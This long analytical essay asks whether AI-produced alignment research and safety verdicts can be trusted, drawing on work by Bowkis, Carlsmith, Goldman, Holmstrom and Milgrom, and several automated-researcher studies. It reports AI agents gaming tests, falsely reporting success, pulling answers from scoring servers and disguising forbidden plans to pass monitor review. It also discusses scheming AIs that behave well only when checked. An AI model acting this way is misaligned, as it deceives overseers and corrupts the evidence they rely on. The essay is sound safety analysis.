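One reason is optimisation pressure, since training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence. It trained models on human approval and had people judge their answers to reading questions and programming problems under time limits. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a post on whether reducing AI "slop" (output that looks good but isn't) would help AI safety, gives a similar anecdote. Models often gave the writer plausible-looking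 mathematical proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove, and Claude 3.5 was the first whose proofs fooled the writer for a while. Those models are old now, but the eleven OpenAI preprints whose mistakes got past the company's internal reviewers suggest that newer models have the same problem on harder material.

Another reason is that AI systems may make alien mistakes, which don't resemble human mistakes, so reviewers don't look for them. The evidence for this is thinner. The test file whose name gives it away is hypothetical, and leaks through subtler clues are possible but have not been observed. Some AI mistakes are also ordinary, like the sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts.

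AI-made research may also be more correlated than human research, since many copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. The Manin conjecture proof may be an example, since all twelve reviews missed the same error. But the tool that found the error ran on an older model from one of the same companies, so in this case a different reviewing procedure was enough to catch it. That is mildly encouraging, although one proof is limited evidence.

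The volume of AI research already makes it hard to check. No group of experts could carefully read all of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in the weeks after their release. Bowkis and colleagues expect large volumes of research to put reviewers under pressure to hurry, and to make it impossible to trace which results depend on which.

Their remaining reason is that methods for aligning a superintelligent system may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use concepts that people don't have. This is a forecast, and there can't be much evidence for it yet. In the mathematical cases so far, experts could confirm an error once someone had pointed it out.

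Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for two models from earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they claim only that reviewed AI research could end up with more errors than reviewed human research. They also doubt that training AI systems on easier stand-in tasks, or splitting a hard judgment into parts that people can check, will solve the problem in their current form.

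### Ten clean studies

The argument about combining evidence is easier to assess with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that, before any testing, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system is scheming. An automated alignment researcher then runs ten studies, and all ten come out clean. If the system is not scheming, each study is certain to come out clean. If it is scheming, each study has a 50% chance of coming out clean.

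If the studies are independent, the chance that a schemer gets through all ten is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. The company could have ended up with ten clean results in two ways. Either the system was scheming and got lucky, with probability 0.2 × 1/1,024, or about 0.0002, or the system was sound, with probability 0.8. The chance of scheming is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.02%, which most people would call safe.

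Suppose instead that all ten studies share an assumption, for instance that the system cannot tell a test from real use. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case a schemer recognises and passes every test. A schemer's chance of ten clean results is then 0.1 (the assumption is false) plus 0.9 × 1/1,024 (the assumption holds and the schemer passes by luck), or about 0.101. Multiplying by 0.2 gives about 0.020, and dividing that by the sum of 0.020 and 0.8 gives about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the risk in the independent case.

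Running more studies of the same kind hardly helps, as the table shows.

| Clean studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

Because the studies share an assumption, running more of them cannot bring the risk below about 2.4%. If an eleventh study does not depend on the assumption and comes out clean, the risk falls from 2.5% to about 1.2%. If researchers instead investigate the assumption itself and cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk falls to about 0.3%. So in this example, an AI that knew where its evidence was weak would look for a different kind of evidence, and a company that rewarded it for the number of clean results would be rewarding work that barely reduces the risk.

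In the example, we know the shared assumption and how likely it is to be false. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in practice some correlations are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, and others are unknown. They imagine ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, a theory that an AI behaves as a character it acquired in training. Correlations can also change abruptly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so becomes unreliable at once.

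Investors made a similar mistake before 2008. Analysts priced securities built from many mortgages, using correlations estimated from years in which house prices had only risen. When prices fell across the country, loans that had looked nearly independent defaulted together.

If the company tried to avoid the problem by having an AI select a few key studies to rely on, it would have to trust the AI's judgment about which studies are key, as Bowkis and colleagues note. They think some existing methods may help, such as diagrams that map which pieces of evidence depend on which. Some engineers already use these diagrams in safety cases.

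Giving each study less weight is the wrong correction for an assumption that all the studies share. One reader of the paper objected that people will know a lot of AI-generated research is poor and will discount each result, so the main harm will be wasted effort rather than false confidence. Millions of AI-written papers might then move people's views about as much as thousands of human ones. Many readers probably will discount results this way, but that can still leave them overconfident. Suppose a sceptical executive credits each of the ten studies with only a 30% chance of catching a schemer, instead of 50%, but still treats them as independent. She would estimate the risk at about 0.7%, less than a third of the 2.5% that remains once the shared assumption is taken into account.

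### When expert judgment deserves trust

These arguments depend heavily on the claim that human judgment about alignment is unreliable, which raises the question of how unreliable it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite in passing a well-known paper on a similar question, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors people make when they trust their intuitions, and Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly. They started from opposing views but found that they mostly agreed.

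Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the expert works in an environment regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and has had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders and intensive care nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't, however experienced they are. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable, because people feel confident whether or not they meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein also warned that someone can be a real expert at some parts of a job and not at others, without knowing which parts those are.

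Alignment researchers seem to be in this position. They get quick, clear feedback on whether code runs and whether an experiment gives the result they expected, and many of them probably have good intuitions about both. Feedback on a research agenda is slow and hard to interpret, since nobody sees how the alternative would have gone. They have had almost no feedback on whether a new kind of AI system is safe. Their 77% agreement on research proposals in Anthropic's TASTE benchmark shows that they share intuitions, but those intuitions could be mistaken. An AI has the same problem, because although it can get far more practice than a person, practice doesn't help much without feedback.

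Carlsmith accepts much of this, but he still thinks that people's judgment of conceptual work is some evidence of its quality. He thinks philosophy, ethics and politics have made real progress, although it is slower and more disputed than progress in science. Some of the clearest progress in philosophy concerns whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which people can check fairly well even when they disagree about the premises. He also asks readers to consider their own experience of thinking about such questions, including when evaluating his essay. Most people would say that thinking helped somewhat, and that is evidence, though Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence applies to it.

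He also asks less of human judgment than some versions of the argument assume. At first, people only have to evaluate work at about the level of the best human researchers, which is much easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence.

Carlsmith also takes comfort from commercial pressure. Companies want to automate product design, business strategy and medical research, which are also hard to evaluate, so he expects them to put a lot of effort into evaluation in general. A commenter on the essay disagreed, for a reason close to Griffin's. A company that hires a bad head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. It can reward an AI for results in the same way, once it is sure of them, and so automate most of its business without learning to judge the work in advance. This seems to be a weakness in Carlsmith's argument. It is less serious for research on drugs or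 bridges, where companies also can't wait for a failure, so evaluation methods developed there may be more useful to alignment.

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt accepts that people will not be able to check much of the work that matters, and asks how good the AIs would need to be for people to rely on them anyway. Like Bowkis and colleagues, he mostly sets scheming aside. He wants to defer to AIs that are only a little above the minimum capability for the job, partly because less capable systems are easier to oversee on a given task. He thinks these AIs would not have to be perfect, because if they were good enough, they would improve the alignment and judgment of their successors, and the process would tend to correct itself. Given a good start and something like a month's lead over whatever outside danger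 they face, he puts the chance that such AIs would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%.

Greenblatt acknowledges that this self-correcting process might not exist or might be very hard to reach, and that relying on AIs in a hurry carries huge risks. Somebody also has to decide that the first AIs are good enough, and he says their quality may be hard to evaluate even where it is possible to improve. That decision is a safety verdict, and people would have to make it before the AIs had improved anything. A modest standard makes the decision easier, since people can more reliably tell whether an AI is about as careful as a good human researcher than whether it is right about everything.

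## How much should good checked work raise trust in work nobody can check?

If people cannot check an AI's safety verdict, they can still consider whether the AI deserves trust. Most of their evidence about the AI is its checked work, such as proofs that passed and experiments that other teams repeated. How much this evidence should raise their trust in the verdict depends on whether the faults the verdict might have would also have shown up in the checked work.

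### Skill, honest effort and hidden aims

To give a good verdict, an AI needs skill at judgment, honest effort, and no hidden aim that a false verdict would serve. Skill includes noticing, for example, that ten reassuring studies share an assumption. Honest effort means applying that skill to the question instead of writing something that merely reads well. Redwood Research's post on deferring to AIs requires all three. It says the AIs should reason well even where feedback is poor or missing, and should apply themselves at least roughly as much as human experts do, including on confusing work that nobody can check.

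An AI can have some of these qualities and lack others. It might work hard and honestly on a verdict and still be a poor judge of evidence. Or it might judge evidence very well but stop as soon as its memo looks convincing, because nobody has rewarded it for going further. A scheming AI might use both skill and diligence to write a misleading memo.

If the AI's proof about the monitoring software passes the proof checker, that is strong evidence that the AI is good at proofs. It is weaker evidence of good judgment, although the AI did have to judge which approach was worth trying. Its knowledge of the software might also help with the safety memo.

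The checks that establish a result most reliably can reveal very little about the author's honesty. A proof that passes a checker, for example, is poor evidence of honest effort, because even a lazy or dishonest author has to do the work to get it accepted. Developers learn little from it about what the AI does when it could get away with less. They learn more from a programming task with faulty tests, if they read how the AI solved it and find that it fixed the program when it could have exploited the tests.

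The proof shows almost nothing about hidden aims, because a schemer would also want its proofs to pass.

### How a clean record changes the odds

A likelihood ratio compares how probable some evidence is under two explanations. If a sound author is twice as likely as a careless one to pass a check, the ratio is 2, and a pass doubles the odds that the author is sound. Odds of 7 to 3 become 14 to 3. If both authors are equally likely to pass, the ratio is 1, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how hard the task is.

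This example uses invented numbers. Before seeing any of an AI's work, its developers think there is a 70% chance that it does sound work everywhere and a 10% chance that it does careless work everywhere. They give the remaining 20% to the chance that it is uneven, meaning that it does sound work where people check and unreliable work where they don't. Sound work fails a check 0.5% of the time, because even good authors make mistakes, and careless work fails 5% of the time. An uneven AI's checked work is sound, so it also fails 0.5% of the time.

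The AI then passes 100 checks in a row. The probability of this is 0.995^100, or about 0.606, for a sound or an uneven author, and 0.95^100, or about 0.006, for a careless one. Multiplying each probability by the developers' starting estimate for that type of author gives 0.424 for sound, 0.121 for uneven and 0.0006 for careless. Dividing 0.424 by the sum of the three gives an updated probability of 77.7% that the author is sound.

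| Clean checks in a row | Sound everywhere | Careless everywhere | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| 100 | 77.7% | 0.1% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.8% | Practically zero | 22.2% |

Clean checks cannot raise the chance that the author is sound above 77.8%. They can rule out the careless author, but the sound and uneven authors stay in their original proportion of 70 to 20. Ruling out the careless author therefore also makes the developers slightly more confident that the author is uneven.

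A failed check can be much more informative than a passed one. If the AI fails its first check, the chance that it is sound drops from 70% to about 37%, and the chance that it is careless rises to about 53%. Passing would have raised the chance that it is sound by only 0.3 percentage points. This is because nearly every author passes a given check, but a careless author fails ten times as often as a sound one.

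A late failure is much less informative. If the AI passes 100 checks and then fails one, the chance that it is sound falls only from 77.7% to 76.9%, because the developers have already almost ruled out carelessness. Such a small drop seems right for a sign error in a long and otherwise good record, but it would be wrong if the AI had rigged a test. The example treats all failures alike, but cheating when it thinks nobody will notice is a reason to doubt the AI's unchecked work in particular.

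The ceiling depends heavily on the developers' starting estimates. Suppose another team also starts at 70% for a sound author, but gives only 2% to an uneven one and 28% to a careless one. Its ceiling is 70 out of 72, or about 97%. A team that gives 28% to an uneven author and 2% to a careless one can never get past about 71%. The two teams could study the same thousand proofs, agree about every one, and still disagree about whether to believe the memo, because they disagree about how likely an AI is to be good at checked work and bad at the rest, which the proofs cannot show.

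The result also depends on the assumption that the uneven author's faults never affect its checked work. Suppose they affect it slightly, so that the uneven author fails 1% of checks instead of 0.5%. After 100 clean checks, the chance of a sound author is then about 85%, and further clean checks keep raising it toward 100%. Even a small effect therefore makes a long record much more valuable, but the developers would have to know how often a sound AI fails checks, and telling 0.5% from 1% takes hundreds of checks.

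Scheming and training to satisfy graders would both make an AI more reliable on work people can check than on work they can't. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post about handing safety work to AI systems, considers an AI that plans to do six-month tasks safely and then defect when asked to create its successor. The post suggests that people might be able to detect such a thought, but the AI's finished tasks would not reveal it. An AI that learned to satisfy graders need not have any such plan. In the essay after his one on automating alignment research, Carlsmith points out that developers who unknowingly reward lies or cheating may give an AI bad motives, though he thinks it is an open question which flaws in training lead to which dangers. An AI that sometimes cheats on its tasks, for example, may have no wish to take over the world. It could still do good work when graders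 can tell the difference and, when they can't, write a weak safety verdict that they would like.

### How laypeople judge experts

People have long faced a similar problem with human experts. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a novice without time to become an expert can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. It considers several kinds of evidence, including the experts' arguments, other experts' opinions, and the two experts' credentials, interests and biases. Goldman, a philosopher, thought their track records might be the best evidence.

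Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes tell whether an expert was right in the past without having the expertise herself, because a claim can be esoteric at one time, meaning that only experts can judge it, and exoteric later, when ordinary people can judge it too. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether that was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see.

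Suppose an astronomer repeatedly predicts eclipses correctly. A novice can infer that the astronomer has some special knowledge and a way of using it, without knowing what either involves. The novice then has a reason to believe the astronomer's other claims about eclipses, including those that nobody alive will be able to check. Goldman makes the same argument about people who repair cars and treat illnesses, since a novice can see that the car runs again or the patient has recovered.

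This inference works only if the novice can see how the earlier claims turned out and the expert didn't get them right by luck. Goldman's example of something nobody achieves by guessing is finding a series of steps that lands a spaceship on the moon. The earlier claims must also come from the same field as the new one, because Goldman defines a track record as the success rate on past questions in that field.

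The expert also has to say what she believes, and Goldman treats this separately from her track record. An expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a financial reason to give strong testimony, however much she knows. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company-sponsored researchers may have been just as competent, so a reader who looked only at competence could have missed the difference.

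### Whether an AI fits Goldman's conditions

An AI that produces proofs meets some of these conditions very well. Its developers can soon find out whether a proof is valid, and nobody writes a long formal proof by luck. But they need to know its failures as well as its successes to work out a success rate. OpenAI published the mathematics its unreleased model produced but, as Sutherland complained, not the problems the model failed to solve.

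It is much less clear that proofs and safety verdicts belong to the same field. The astronomer who was right about ten eclipses uses the same calculations for the eleventh. Her record supports her much less if she says there is life on other planets, though that is also a question in astronomy, because she has to weigh different evidence with different methods and none of her earlier claims about alien life have been settled. An AI that moves from proofs to safety verdicts is more like the astronomer in this second case. Its record is more relevant if it has explained experiments in ways that correctly predicted new results, because writing a verdict also involves weighing rival explanations.

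Lange (2025) considers when people should defer to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts, and notes that some systems already detect diseases such as cancer earlier and more precisely than doctors. Researchers can establish that accuracy because later tests show who had the disease. Nobody has a comparable accuracy figure for an AI's safety verdicts, so developers have to decide whether the AI is accurate before they can ask whether to defer to it.

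The sincerity condition is the hardest for an AI to meet. Goldman says that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover, because she can ask who is paying the expert. An AI's developers know how they trained it but not what aims the training produced, and those aims are among the hardest things for them to discover. Sincerity also matters more for an AI than for the astronomer, who has little to gain by being right about this century's eclipses and lying about the next century's.

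Asking more AIs for their opinion may not help much. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show when a second expert's agreement adds nothing. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, whether he is right or wrong, so even the thousandth follower's agreement provides no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The same is true of a less obedient follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time when the guru is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong, because the ratio is still 1. So ten copies of an AI that approve its safety memo add to the case for it only if they would have been less likely to approve a bad one.

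Goldman also argues that a novice who has verified someone's expertise can reasonably expect that person's students to have similar knowledge and methods, although he warns that some experts are better at passing on their expertise than others. An AI company might want to reason the same way about a new model that an older, trusted model helped train. It would need some evidence that good judgment passes between models, not only skill at the tasks that people could check during training.

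### When people reward only what they can measure

Developers often train an AI with checks similar to the ones used to judge its work, so its record reflects what training has rewarded. That training may also affect how the AI approaches work nobody can check, for example by teaching it to neglect that work. By contrast, checking an astronomer's predictions against eclipses doesn't teach her to neglect her other work.

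Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a similar problem among employers and workers. They begin with the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, and more on the narrow skills the tests measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina geography teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating, which an alignment researcher would call reward hacking.

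One of their models concerns a contractor who renovates a home. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. He is paid a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on the measured part. He decides how to divide his attention, and the burden of the work depends only on the total attention he gives. He likes his work up to a point, so he will do some of it without a bonus.

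If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, only attention to the schedule earns the contractor extra money. Attention to detail takes him just as much effort, so he gives all his attention to the schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured attention to detail, so the bonus makes the renovation worthless. If the homeowner pays a fixed sum, the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work and to divide it as the homeowner prefers. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind uncertain pay.

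The result can reverse if work on one task makes the other easier. In the more general version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work gets harder for the worker as he does more of it. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes the other, and it is negative if work on one makes the other easier.

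Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2. If the tasks compete and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.25, the expression equals 0.5. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.25, it equals 1.5, so the best bonus is three times as large. A teacher whose lessons in basic skills also make it easier to teach creative thinking should get a larger bonus for test scores than one who has to choose between teaching basic skills and teaching creative thinking.

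Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is only an analogy here, because an AI does not earn wages or get tired. Still, developers have limited computing power for training, and an AI agent often has a limited budget for a project. If training rewards the agent for experiments that replicate, and never for thinking about which experiments are worth running, the agent may well put more into making experiments replicate and less into choosing them. But training on checked work might also improve unchecked work, for example if learning to be careful with proofs made an AI more careful when writing safety verdicts. The model shows that the difference between these outcomes matters a great deal, but it cannot show which one occurs in an AI.

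They also suggest giving the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the employer can reward the first worker strongly without distracting the second. A company could similarly train one AI for proofs and another for safety verdicts, but the first AI's good record would then be even weaker evidence about the second. The company could also keep some checks out of training and use them only to find out how the AI behaves, which is closer to the fixed wage. Carlsmith says in a footnote that training on a measure of trustworthiness is quite different from using it to validate the result.

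### Evaluating the author as well as the work

Developers can use a passed check on a proof in both kinds of evaluation that Carlsmith distinguishes, output-focused and process-focused. They can be almost certain that the proof is valid and still learn little from it about the AI's other work.

Carlsmith expects process-focused evidence to matter more as people become less able to assess the work directly. If they cannot assess it at all, process-focused evidence is the only evidence they have.

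A record of checked work is only one part of this evidence. Carlsmith also wants experiments on how an AI's behaviour changes from one setting to another, and tools for looking inside it. He also considers training an AI to do research just as a trusted researcher named Bob does. Developers might then trust the AI on questions where they cannot check its answers, because they would trust Bob on them. He leaves it open whether this would work, even in principle, but thinks researchers could study it by experiment. Scheming could undermine any evidence from behaviour, and perhaps some of the evidence from inside the AI.

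In his next essay, Carlsmith gives a reason for optimism. He is confident that his best friend, also called Bob, would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. People often rightly trust each other in situations they have never tested. He also notes that people can study an AI far more thoroughly than they can study Bob, by putting it in an enormous range of situations at computer speed, changing one detail at a time, and seeing which detail produced a bad response. He thinks AIs may soon undergo much more behavioural testing than people do, even people in positions where trust matters most.

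Developers lack some of the grounds Carlsmith has for trusting Bob, though. Bob is human, and Carlsmith knows a great deal about how humans who behave like Bob usually turn out. Carlsmith lists several reasons the same step is harder with an AI. Developers may misjudge its behaviour even in safe tests, they cannot safely create some important situations, and they understand little about how it works inside. The AI may also be trying to mislead them.

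### One system, one set of habits

Still, there is a good argument that checked work should count for a lot. The same network, after the same training, wrote both the proofs and the memo, and it has no separate part for judging safety. If it has a habit of not going back to test its assumptions, that habit should sometimes cause trouble in its programs and experiments, where people would notice. This is the leak in the earlier example, where it raised the chance of a sound author after the same 100 clean checks from 77.7% to about 85%.

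Much checked research also requires judgment. An AI that keeps producing replicable experiments has usually had to decide which comparisons would be informative and which surprising results were probably bugs. As its record extends to more kinds of work, especially kinds it was not trained on, it becomes harder to believe that the AI is careful only where somebody is checking, and the simpler explanation is that it is careful in general.

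Redwood Research similarly assumes in its plan that once people have ruled out scheming, tampering with the training data and attacks that hijack the AI, the ordinary changes that come with time and new tasks are unlikely on their own to make good behavioural tests highly misleading. It adds that developers will probably want some tests that look very different from real use, and that the change from those tests to relying on the AIs will be massive.

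The main weakness of the argument is that training also differs between checked and unchecked work. Developers can give an AI accurate feedback on its proofs, but mostly only their opinion on its safety memos. A single training process could therefore teach it to write correct proofs, and safety memos that are persuasive but not necessarily right. Kahneman and Klein found that human experts also become uneven in this way. The AI's proofs are weak evidence about its memos if it got its habits mainly from accurate feedback on particular tasks, but much stronger evidence if it learned a general habit of care, perhaps partly from the human writing it was first trained on. Only experiments on how skill and conduct carry over from checked to unchecked work can show which is closer to the truth.

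Checked work is better evidence when an uneven author is more likely to fail it. Suppose the developers give the AI ten questions that resemble a safety verdict. People can establish the answers afterwards, and the AI cannot tell the questions apart from its unchecked work. A sound author gets each one right 95% of the time, and a careless or uneven author 80% of the time. If the AI gets all ten right, the chance that it is sound rises from 70% to about 93%, compared with 77.7% after the hundred proofs.

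## Does research skill carry over from checkable tasks to matters of judgment?

If AI systems that became very good at checkable research also developed good judgment, developers would have less reason to doubt their safety verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the idea that this might happen. On this view, if developers keep training AI systems by trial and reward on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks, the systems' skills will extend to other tasks, including ones that are hard to supervise.

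People who think skill carries over from checkable tasks to matters of judgment can point to writing, which AI systems already do fairly well even though no test settles whether an essay is good. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a fuzzy task that people can judge reliably, so developers can train AI systems on people's ratings of it, and the skill need not have come from proofs and programs. That seems right about writing, but it leaves open whether skill carries over to other kinds of judgment. A better test is a task on which people can't easily give an AI reliable feedback, such as open-ended research.

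### Research with a score to raise

AI agents have done best at alignment research when they had a numerical score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model teaches a larger, stronger one. Researchers use this setup, which Collin Burns and others studied in a 2023 paper, because people may one day have to train AI systems smarter than themselves. They hope the strong model will learn something useful from its teacher's flawed answers and surpass its teacher.

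The measure of success, performance gap recovered, compares the strong model with its teacher and with a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the copy gets 80%. If the strong model gets 70% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5. A score of 0 means it does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the copy.

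The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could make unlimited submissions to the scoring server, so part of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting their methods to one test.

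The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues also used one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems. The model improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suspect that they did not apply the method well, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data at hand.

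The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but had not predicted the hacks.

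These results provide a lot of evidence about the agents' skill at finding methods and less about their judgment. The researchers chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and Anthropic says the result does not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

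A trial during development is more informative about judgment. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and agents using it did much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents that had committed to them wasted effort instead of changing course after early failures. The researchers did not repeat this trial at full scale. If the result holds up, the agents succeeded mainly by learning quickly from failed attempts, since they could not tell in advance which ideas were good.

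Human researchers weren't much better at predicting which directions would work. Many of the agents' successes came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, and they wonder whether research needs taste at all or only a diverse set of ideas. Diverse ideas may be enough when each one gets a score within hours, but they aren't enough for a safety verdict, where ideas get no score.

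Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came closer to everyday alignment work. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, saying things the model knows to be false, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score.

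The score combined three to five benchmarks for the same misbehaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new method closed. They took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The rules barred agents from using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

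For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

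However, the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and had no chance to revise them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas. The result mostly shows that many scored attempts beat a single careful guess. Comparing single guesses from the agents and the humans would take a different experiment.

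In another test, 30 runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is a little surprising, since starting directions helped so much in the weak-to-strong study. One possible reason is that every run here began with a survey of published research and the agents stayed close to it, so they needed little research taste where the literature already contained a good approach. For example, on the problem of agreeing with mistaken users, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that builds on earlier work.

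In an early follow-up, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the unfinished model's score on a Petri audit of the ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this score, so the result shows little about misbehaviour that the audit does not cover.

People made the most important judgments in this project. Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems, chose and validated the benchmarks, and decided which side effects would disqualify a method. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalise. The agents' success therefore depended on somebody knowing that one benchmark was not enough and finding others that tested the same misbehaviour in different ways. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not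 extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also point out that the agents have no benchmark to work against when a problem is too new or rare for anyone to have built one.

Some agents cheated here too. After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' records, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. The researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark, or had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past review. The researchers did not report any of the excluded methods. The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor flagged, and the model that confirmed the cases had also done the research.

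### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to judge for itself whether its research was good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. The agents therefore could not look up the answers, and the papers' original authors, who were experts on those questions, could grade the agents' work.

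One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model and computing time for experiments to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

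The agents did all the engineering, searching the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing setups with almost no help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the original authors clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments bizarre and thought that the agent had made many of its choices after seeing the results. The agent appeared to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and it gave little justification for its small training set. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, called its main conclusion "a huge leap" because the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both reviewers also found the papers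 very hard to read, so the agents did badly at explaining their own research even though writing is the usual example of a fuzzy skill that AI systems have.

The reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to ones the human authors had started with. The agents were worse at deciding what to do next. They tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours and then never changed course, although it had about 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

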